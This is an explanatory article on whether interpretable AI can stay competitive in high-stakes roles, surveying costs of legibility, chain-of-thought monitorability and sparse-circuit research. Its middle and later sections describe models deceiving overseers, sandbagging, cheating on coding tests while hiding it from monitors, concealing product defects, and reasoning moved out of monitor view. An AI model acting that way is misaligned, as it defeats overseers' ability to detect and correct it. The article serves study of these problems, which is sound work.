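# Reserving legible AI for high-stakes roles: can it stay competitive there?

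## What does it mean to reserve legible AI for high-stakes roles?

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the system performs well. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows. Its developers can test what it does, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, and they cannot be sure it will behave the same way in situations they haven't tested. Engineers call such a system a black box.

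Some researchers want to build legible AI, which designers constrain so that humans can follow the concepts it uses or the reasoning that leads to its outputs. Developers train unconstrained systems for performance alone. Making a system legible usually takes more money or computing power, or lowers its performance, and these drawbacks are called the legibility cost. If the legibility cost is high, most buyers will prefer unconstrained systems and legible AI will lose most of the market.

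One strategy is to accept that loss and use legible systems only for a short list of jobs in which a hidden fault could do great damage. Unconstrained systems would do everything else. Each job on the list is a reserved role, meaning that people use only legible systems for it, by choice or because a rule requires it. Candidates include critical infrastructure, the oversight of other AI systems, and alignment research, which is the study of how to make AI do what people intend.

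### Which jobs go to which systems

The clearest recent statement of the idea is *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by Logan Riggs Smith. He works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The post proposes using general black boxes for low-stakes work, such as some coding and mathematical proofs that someone can verify, and narrow, robust models for high-stakes work in banks, the electric grid and medicine.

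Work can be "low stakes" in this sense and still matter a great deal, as mathematics can. A bad proof does little harm, because a checker rejects it and someone tries again. Riggs Smith made the same distinction in an earlier post, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, which treated self-driving cars as high-stakes. Nobody can check a car's decision to brake before the car acts on it. The distinction seems to depend on whether people can easily check the output. If they can, they have less need to understand the system that produced it.

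Suppose a completely interpretable model needs ten times as much training as its rivals, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Completely interpretable here means that engineers can cleanly debug the model and make strong claims about its robustness. Riggs Smith thinks such models would still support a multi-billion-dollar industry. For example, a company looking for the biological markers of dementia could train its model ten times longer, read the markers out of the finished network and sell the findings.

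The extra computing power needed for training stays manageable because the models are small. Networks for medical imaging have roughly 10 to 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), while a large general model can have a trillion. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data. With equal data, an imaging network of 100 million parameters that took ten times the normal computing power to train would still need only a thousandth of what the trillion-parameter model needs.

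That argument depends as much on the model being narrow as on it being interpretable. A program that reads scans can be narrow, but an AI that does alignment research or checks a general model's work probably has to be broad, because its subject is whatever the general model can do. A tenfold penalty is also much larger in absolute terms for a broad model. The post therefore supports the wider strategy much less well for risky jobs that need a broad model than for those a narrow model can do.

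The legible AI proposed for these roles does not exist yet. Riggs Smith says interpretability remains unsolved, and gives one research direction a 40% chance of solving the full problem. If that direction worked, large labs could train a big general model to search for useful programs, then distil single tasks from it into interpretable models.

### What "legible" can mean

People use the word for at least three different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

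A network may represent the world in human concepts. For example, it might have an internal variable that tracks whether a patient has a tumour, which a person could read once they found it. Being able to read such variables gives some assurance about what the system's internal model contains, including facts that never appear in its output, but less about what the system will do with those facts.

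A system may also reason in readable text. Large language models write one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. A model can therefore work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Overseers can read these steps without special tools and sometimes spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. But they see only the reasoning the model writes out, not the large computation inside the network that produces each fragment.

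*Limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses AlphaGo to illustrate the problem. AlphaGo is a Go program that combines a search through possible moves with neural networks that judge positions. It could show its search move by move, but the most important part, how it judges one position to be better than another, would stay hidden. Human experts have much the same limitation, since mastery of a field often consists of a well-trained intuition that they cannot explain. The essay also warns that demanding explanations from black boxes can do harm. One obvious risk is that the expert or model learns to give explanations that merely sound right.

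In the most demanding sense, an AI is legible if engineers understand the mechanism that produces its outputs. Engineers can show how a sorting algorithm sorts any list, including lists nobody has tried. If they could do the same for a neural network, they would have assurance about situations they hadn't tested. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by encountering it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. Amodei also wrote that opacity was keeping AI out of many applications, including high-stakes finance, which suggests that some buyers already want this kind of assurance.

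The research direction that Riggs Smith favours, tensor networks, aims at mechanism. In an ordinary layer of a neural network, a function such as ReLU sets negative values to zero. Which parts of the layer are active therefore depends on the input, and the weights (the numbers that training has fixed) do not show by themselves what the layer will do. A bilinear layer drops that switch. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, L and R, multiplies the two results together element by element, and passes the product through a third matrix, D:

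y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

If you write this out, each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

The coefficients T come from the weights alone, so an engineer can study T once and learn something that holds for every input. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes the advantage as a shift in focus from particular data to the weights themselves, and adds that these layers compose, which makes structure across the whole network visible.

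However, a mechanism can be analysable without being understandable. Riggs Smith concedes that nobody yet knows how to define the meaningful parts into which researchers would like to divide a network, such as features and circuits. An engineer can know all of a network's algebra without knowing which part of it corresponds to a tumour.

Other researchers have built tools that turn a network's internal activity into English sentences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, argues that these tools fall short because a reader cannot trace which part of the activity produced a sentence, and the tool can make up the reasoning that overseers want to monitor.

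Anyone who reserves a job for "legible" AI has to decide which kind of legibility the job needs. A supervisor who wants to catch an AI cutting corners in its research may learn a lot from its chain of thought, but an operator who needs to know that a grid controller will never open the wrong breaker needs something much closer to an understanding of the controller's mechanism.

### Why legibility should cost something

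The simplest reason to expect legible AI to perform worse is that legibility is a constraint. Legible systems are a subset of all the systems a developer could train on a given budget, so the best legible system can at most match the best system overall. Real training does not find the best possible system, so a constraint can occasionally help. Requiring legibility should still usually lower performance, but we can't infer from this by how much.

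*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers a more specific reason. It centres on an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond.

The vault has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate well. A learned predictor takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault took those actions. Humans judge which predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good score from the second model.

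Many of the plans in that search are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted video looks perfect in both cases. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show. ARC's problem is how to extract that information.

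The natural first attempt is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans train it on simple cases where they know the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly on hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match on the simple cases. If the diamond is stolen and the camera has been tampered with in a way humans can't detect, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator says the diamond is still there.

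Christiano and colleagues then play a game in which a "builder" proposes a fix and a "breaker" looks for a scenario that defeats it. Two rounds are relevant to the drawbacks of legibility.

In one, the builder proposes using AI assistants to speed up the ordinary work of science until people have learned whatever the predictor has learned and can correctly label even sophisticated tampering. The breaker replies that gradient descent is more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, repeatedly adjusts every weight in whichever direction reduces the error, whether or not the change makes sense to anyone. Science, in the broad sense used here, improves a picture of the world only through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge for the same effort. The paper's example is a future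 version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also break down and explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape.

The builder then tries to skip science with a speculative method called imitative generalization, in which a computer searches directly for the change to the human picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions. The breaker responds with ontology mismatch, the case where an AI's model of the world uses concepts that do not correspond to human ones. The best predictive model may contain nothing that matches "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the video very well but have no clear way to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

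Some mismatches are easy to bridge. If the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, a short program can scan the points, find the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. Others look harder to bridge. For example, an AI might forecast society from principles about memes that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. The authors worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the network's internal structures don't resemble anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

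ARC deliberately looks for worst cases and rejects a proposal if it fails in even one plausible scenario, however unlikely. The argument therefore shows that legibility could take a great deal of time and resources, but not that it does. Christiano and colleagues grant that language models may turn out to use mostly human concepts. They also suggest that people who already had the alien model might work out how it corresponds to familiar things in a few years, much faster than they could have discovered it through science. Even a few years would be a long delay for a developer with a competitor.

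### The exception that the strategy takes up

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised a natural question about the report: why not train the AI to use human concepts in the first place? His proposal was to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. In symbols, roughly:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (difficulty of understanding the network)

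The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for readability. In his own version, which he called cartoonish, Karnofsky imagined people doing "digital neuroscience" on the model. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score better than one whose neurons matched nothing familiar.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, replied that the breaker had already addressed this idea. If the best predictor is incomprehensible, forcing it to use human concepts makes it predict worse, and a developer who skips the constraint will outcompete those who keep it. She added that the idea might work in practice if the competitive disadvantage were not that big and developers coordinated to avoid building the scarier systems, but that ARC was not looking for a solution of that form.

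The follow-up question was whether every other remedy in the report carried a similar cost. ARC answered that added cost matters less when it falls on the reporter than on the predictor. Suppose training the predictor costs 100 and training the reporter costs 10. Doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110 to 120, which a developer can probably accept. Changing how the predictor learns could increase the 100 instead, and might also rule out the concepts that made the predictor efficient. Karnofsky's proposal and most designs for legible AI change the predictor.

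Paul Christiano worried instead that nobody could write the extra term. If the score rewards networks in which neuroscientists find interesting things, training will produce neurons that look interesting but have little to do with the computation. He conceded that the proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, but then most of the benefit would come from their progress.

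Reserving legible AI for high-stakes roles makes both of Cotra's conditions easier to meet because fewer jobs are at issue. The disadvantage of using legible AI has to be small only by the standards of the role in question, and people have to coordinate only on those roles, not on AI in general. For example, if an electricity company refuses to buy an unreadable grid controller, that controller has no advantage in that market, however well it performs.

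ARC wanted more than this because Christiano and colleagues did not trust the idea of simply avoiding systems that pick incomprehensible plans. If such systems work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them and may deploy them despite everyone else's efforts. Reserving high-stakes roles for legible AI leaves that incentive in place, so it relies on keeping other systems out of a few jobs while the incentive operates everywhere else.

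The SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond, is a useful test of whether legible AI can stay competitive in high-stakes roles. Guarding the diamond seems like an ideal role to reserve, since the job is easy to define and a hidden failure would be costly. But thieves will use the best planning they can get, and a legible guard that predicts less well than they do may lose the diamond even if it reports the loss accurately.

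### Competitive at which jobs?

Whether a disadvantage counts as small depends on what the developer needs to keep up with. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without completely losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

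A legible system can fail either test. It might take too long to train, or it might be affordable but too weak or too specialised for anyone to want it. Legibility also adds to the cost of training. Hubinger points out that a method that relies on inspecting models could become uncompetitive because models hardly ever pass the inspection. The developer would have to pay for another model each time one turned out to be unreadable.

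Whether a proposal meets the second criterion depends on which jobs the AI must fill, a question Hubinger's assessments raise repeatedly. One proposal trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model while answering questions. Hubinger expects this to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, so its overall competitiveness depends on which kind of work is mostly in demand. Another proposal trains an agent for a single problem or environment while humans inspect its internals. Its prospects depend on whether general AI is practically feasible and economically necessary. The usefulness of two more restricted designs, microscope AI and STEM AI, also depends on what people want advanced AI for.

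A developer who reserves legible AI for a few roles still aims for performance competitiveness, but in fewer jobs. Any system is competitive if the list of jobs is short enough. Hubinger closes this loophole by insisting that a proposal should also reduce existential risk compared with what would have happened anyway. Doing nothing would fail this test, even though it is perfectly safe. A proposal could pass by showing how to build safe advanced AI, by producing systems strong enough to help with alignment research, or by giving its developers a decisive advantage that they could use to reduce the risk.

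This makes it harder to choose roles. A legible network that reads medical scans could save lives and still do little about dangerous AI elsewhere. Hubinger's list names alignment research, but that is also one of the broad jobs for which the small-model arithmetic no longer works. Neither criterion is quantified. How far a team can go in using legible AI depends on how long its lead is and how much of that lead legibility actually uses up.

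## How much capability or money does legibility cost?

Researchers have measured the disadvantage of legible systems in two ways. They can take two systems that perform equally well and measure how much more computing power the legible one needed, or give both systems the same computing power and measure how much worse the legible one performs. The results are in different units, and a large increase in computing power on the first measure can correspond to a small drop in performance on the second. The reported differences range from almost nothing to a factor of a thousand.

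### Readable reasoning

The idea of a "legibility tax" goes back to an experiment on school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. They trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful model's solutions. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow but more accurate than the helpful model's, and this difference in accuracy is the legibility tax.

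Training rewards today's reasoning models for the final answer, not for writing to a verifier, so it favours whatever chain of thought helps to produce that answer. Overseers read the text afterwards and hope for monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. This demands less than a complete account of the computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the working.

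OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, in which a second language model acts as the monitor. Some change one thing in the tested model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solution routes. Human experts list the routes beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output from the reasoning, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

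The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as a simple product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

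To see what developers give up for monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then trained every model on the same mathematics, science and coding problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with the same average pass rate on three standard tests.

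Researchers found that a developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort, get comparable capability and monitor it more easily. This is probably because a larger network does more computation for each fragment of text it writes, so more of the work can happen inside the network, where a monitor can't read it. The smaller model has to write more, which takes more inference compute (the computing power needed to run a model). For example, using invented numbers, a model with a tenth of the parameters that writes 30 times as much text uses about three times the compute, because the compute per fragment grows roughly with the number of parameters.

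OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, but it also uses the term for the performance lost when compute is held fixed. A developer could instead use the extra compute to let the large model reason longer, and it would then perform slightly better than the small one. Choosing the small model means giving up that slight advantage for much better monitoring.

The tax could be higher than these results suggest. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The test problems also resembled the training problems, so a small model that matches a large one there might fall behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time. Even if its owner is willing to pay for the extra text, a system that has to react within a second can't write 30 times as much first.

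A developer who gives up capability or spends more money for legibility still gets imperfect monitoring. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. But monitorability was very low in Scruples, an evaluation that tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

As a cheaper supplement, OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had initially reasoned only briefly, and it costs extra only in cases someone wants to inspect. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. These preliminary results suggest that an overseer doesn't need to pay for long reasoning on every task.

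### Mechanisms that engineers can analyse

An overseer who reads a chain of thought still knows little about the network that produced it. Making the network itself understandable has cost far more, at least in the design with the clearest results so far. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the standard type of language model) with nearly all their weights set to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An ordinary "dense" network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many unrelated jobs. This is difficult when each neuron has only a few connections, so concepts tend to end up in a few identifiable places.

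Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. For each task, the researchers removed parts of the model to find the smallest circuit that could still do it. They compared sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

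The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, another separates single from double, and a later part of the network copies the type to the place where the quotation has to close. The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is something people hope to do by understanding a mechanism. The circuit that counts nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

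The legible models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much training and inference compute as dense models of comparable capability, whereas Riggs Smith assumed a tenfold penalty. His argument about narrow models still partly holds, because even with a thousandfold penalty, a 100-million-parameter imaging network would need only a tenth of the training compute of a trillion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. This assumes that a penalty measured on small language models carries over to medical imaging, which it may not. A broad model isn't small enough to offset the penalty, so a training run that would normally cost $100 million would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and a query that normally costs one cent would cost $1 to $10.

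Better engineering could make the sparse models somewhat more efficient. Many of their neurons do nothing, and the software doesn't yet take full advantage of the zero weights. But Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones, and consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model from scratch with their method. Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

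The compute figure also leaves out human labour. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. At that rate, a thousand behaviours would take one person about four working years, unless AI systems took over the interpreting.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single weights could be explained on their own. It used Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an older dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained, far more than in the dense ones, and the zeros need no explanation. So sparsity makes models easier to interpret well beyond a few hand-picked circuits, but the follow-up doesn't make sparsity cheaper.

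Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by explaining only a narrow set of a model's behaviours, such as deception. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. In an early test, they changed how the sparse model represented the quotation type and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This method could make the dense model easier to inspect, but it would not produce a legible system that could replace it.

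Bilinear layers, the building blocks of the tensor networks that Riggs Smith favours, give up much less performance. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares three versions of a language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories. One uses bilinear layers, and the others use ReGLU and SwiGLU, two common designs that engineers can't analyse in the same way. The table gives each version's final loss (lower is better).

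| Held fixed | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When the models trained for the same number of passes, the bilinear model came last, and SwiGLU could match it with 6% fewer passes. The difference almost disappeared with training time fixed instead, evidently because the bilinear model processes data faster. Bilinear layers therefore put a developer at a disadvantage of about 6% if data is scarce, but almost none if computing power is the constraint.

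That experiment changed only one type of layer. A full bilinear transformer also replaces the attention layers, which move information between places in the text. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) cites several earlier studies, including one by Riggs Smith, as finding that such models perform about as well as standard transformers on language tasks. A rougher estimate in circulation is that the worst-case slowdown for tensor-transformers is 15%, which is still far smaller than a factor of 100.

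However, a bilinear network gives the buyer only algebra that people might be able to understand, whereas sparse training produces small circuits that people have actually understood. The algebra also takes work to use. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, every output has a coefficient for every pair of inputs, so there are 512³, or about 134 million, coefficients. With two such layers stacked, each output depends on products of four inputs, and the number rises to 512⁵, or about 35 trillion, before any simplification. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* notes that the complete tensor for a deep network can be too large to write out, and handles it as a collection of smaller ones. The 6% and 15% figures cover training such a network but not the work of understanding it.

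### Is the cost rising?

Keeping a model's reasoning readable probably means giving up some capability. Overseers learn from a chain of thought because the model needs to write to solve hard problems. If a model can solve the same problems inside the network, overseers may learn much less from the text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two abilities that could undermine monitoring. The first is performing well without a chain of thought. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, which might also help it hide something. The paper found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without visible text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. It describes both measures as imperfect proxies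 for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Perplexity is another way to express how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover from 5 December 2026, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently turn into finished models that can do more without writing out their reasoning. If that is right, developers can't keep reasoning visible just by avoiding a few risky techniques, because ordinary pretraining also improves models' ability to work without visible reasoning.

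The evidence is a correlation, and companies usually change other things when they lower perplexity. Architecture may add to the effect. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it outputs anything. OpenAI's Astra reportedly has this design, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers saw less of the model's reasoning in visible text.

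Other results make the trend less clear. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability rises with model size but falls quickly as models get more post-training (the stages after pretraining) and more time to reason. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training, so this result is hard to reconcile with the November finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The effect may depend on training details. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations of two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

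One apparent decline in those evaluations turned out to be a statistical error. The evaluation concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. It gave the model a reason to answer wrongly and checked whether the monitor detected this. The monitorability score seemed to drop late in one run, but Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. It still gave some wrong answers by chance, and the original method counted these as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. The corrected method uses some of the samples to pick the problems where the model really does sandbag, then scores the monitor on the remaining samples. From about step 600, too few problems qualified for OpenAI to report a score.

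The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A model can be harder to monitor without increasing the capability or money a developer gives up for legibility. But if new models improve partly by moving their reasoning out of the text, a developer who insists on readable reasoning has to forgo some of the improvement, and more of it each time. The smaller model that reasons for longer would still be available, but it would have to match increasingly strong rivals. OpenAI's November study tracked proxies rather than what developers give up, so the size of any increase is unknown.

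### Training monitorability back in

Developers may also be able to train a model to be more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to produce good answers but does nothing to preserve the information a monitor needs. They add a separate training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it.

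For each prompt x, the model produces several pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. Pair i then earns the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where n is the number of pairs and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is on average after all the chains of thought for that prompt. Suppose there are four, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0 after the other three. The average is 0.2, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, a high reward. If the output is equally likely whichever chain of thought comes first, the reward is zero, because reading the text would not help anyone to predict the output.

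The model could learn a private code, in which harmless-looking phrases predict its behaviour but only the model can interpret them. The method therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. It also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't increase its reward by improving those that are already clear. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

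The first test comes closest to measuring the cost of legibility. Long reasoning is expensive, so companies have a reason to train models to reason briefly. Anwar and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and its average chain of thought on a set of difficult science questions shrank from 71 sentences to 24. They scored the reasoning on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A language model judges whether a human can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output (coverage). The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

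The new training stage then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in text. It did worse on competition mathematics, where it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. A simpler method that rewarded longer reasoning was competitive in this test, so some of the benefit may come from writing more.

Length explains less in the other experiments. In a coding test, Anwar and colleagues used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. In a customer-service test, they used a model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and obscure its reasons. In a third test, a model that had not been trained to misbehave received requests for harmful help. The table shows how well a monitor did before and after the new training, and the average length of the chain of thought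 in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Test | Measure of the monitor | Before | After | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Share of cheating detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 53 | 237 |
| Customer service | Share of deception detected | 39.5% | 93.1% | 124 | 122 |
| Harmful requests | Average accuracy on safe and unsafe cases | 63.8% | 74.6% | 482 | 429 |

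In the coding test, the model wrote over four times as much. Anwar and colleagues also rewarded a model only for length, and it wrote about the same amount, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. In the other two tests, monitoring improved even though the text became slightly shorter. Some of the cost of legibility therefore seems avoidable, since different training could have made the models easier to monitor without making them write more.

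The repairs are incomplete. In the coding test, cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, but the monitor missed most of what remained. In customer service, the model still denied a defect in about a quarter of the cases where there was one, compared with under 1% for the original model. Models without an induced fault sometimes gained little. On the science questions, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to 62% more sentences after the new training, but the share of its chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error.

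The developer also has to pay for an extra training run, which lasted 700 steps in the customer-service test. Calculating the reward adds little sampling to that run, because the reinforcement learning method already draws several answers to each prompt, but larger groups of answers take much more compute to score. Anwar and colleagues expect sampling and scoring to take more compute for agents that work through many steps. They report that performance on general knowledge and competition mathematics held up or improved. They don't know whether the gains would survive further training or hold against a model that tries to evade monitoring, particularly as models get better at reasoning without text. The last doubt seems the most serious, because a chain of thought can predict an output very well and still leave out why the model chose it.

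### The price of human concepts

None of these experiments restricts a frontier model to human concepts, the form of legibility at issue in the argument about ontology mismatch. Karnofsky's penalty for incomprehensibility could be used to run such an experiment. Researchers would train a series of models with the same data and compute, raise the penalty's weight λ from one model to the next, and measure how much performance falls with each increase. But Christiano's objection still applies, because nobody knows how to write the penalty.

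Weight sparsity is the nearest substitute, but it rewards a network for having few connections, whether or not the remaining parts match anything a person would recognise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability, and that even in their models a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other work. They also suggest that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, the penalty for legibility at the frontier could not be expressed as a multiple of compute, because no amount of compute would produce an understandable model with the same abilities.

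The penalty of 100 to 1,000 times is also hard to extrapolate from. Gao and colleagues measured it on small models, and their most ambitious proposal for larger ones is a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They also defined capability as pretraining loss, but someone filling a reserved role needs to know how much worse the legible system would do that particular job. The same difference in loss might be harmless in one job and disqualifying in another.

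## When is a costlier legible system worth using in a role?

A tenfold cost can be trivial or ruinous, depending on how much work it applies to and what could go wrong in that work. A simple cost model, in which all the dollar amounts and failure rates are invented, makes these conditions easier to see.

### The total bill

Suppose a share r of all AI spending goes to reserved roles, and legibility multiplies the cost of that work by k. Everyone else pays the same as before. If total spending used to be 1, it becomes

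(1 − r) + rk = 1 + r(k − 1)

Riggs Smith assumed a tenfold cost penalty for legible systems in *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes*. If reserved roles make up 1% of spending before the penalty, the same work costs 9% more in total. If they make up 20%, it costs 2.8 times as much.

Gooen (2026) makes this argument with a larger multiple in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. If 0.1% of a system's actions cost a hundred times as much, the total cost rises by only about 10%. Gooen points out that the usual worry about losing to less careful rivals assumes that a developer pays the extra cost on every action.

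The "− 1" in the formula is easy to forget. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a model that has to produce four answers instead of one on 10% of its tasks has an overhead of 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post about the essay, pointed out that the overhead is 30%, because the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

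The formula can also be rearranged to find how much work people could reserve if they accepted a 10% rise in total spending. The multiples in the table span the range of measured and estimated costs.

| Cost multiple k | Largest share of spending in reserved roles |
|---|---|
| 1.15 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

However, k depends on r. Training is a one-off cost that the developer has to recover from the tasks the system does. If a broad legible model costs $1 billion to train, training adds $1 to the cost of each task if it does a billion tasks, but $100 if it does only ten million because people use it in just a few roles. A shorter list of roles therefore makes each task more expensive, unless the models are small and cheap to train.

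The dangerous work also has to account for only a small share of spending. Gooen suggests identifying the most critical tasks, or redesigning work so that the critical part is small, as companies do when they give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account. Gooen expects this to be possible but concedes that risk could be spread across too many tasks.

A small increase in total spending can be a large increase for the operators who pay it. In the example where total spending rises by 9%, the costs of operating reserved systems rise tenfold. Leike thought that even a 10% disadvantage might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who buy access to a model over the internet can easily switch to another.

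### One operator's choice

Suppose an operator can give a task to an unconstrained system for $1 or to a legible system for $10. The unconstrained system causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks and the legible one once in 20,000. If each failure does $1 million of harm, the expected harm per task is $100 with the unconstrained system and $50 with the legible one. The operator therefore pays $9 more per task to avoid $50 of expected harm, a net gain of $41.

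In general, the legible system is the better choice for the operator if

extra cost + forgone value < (fall in failure probability) × (harm) × (share of the harm the operator bears)

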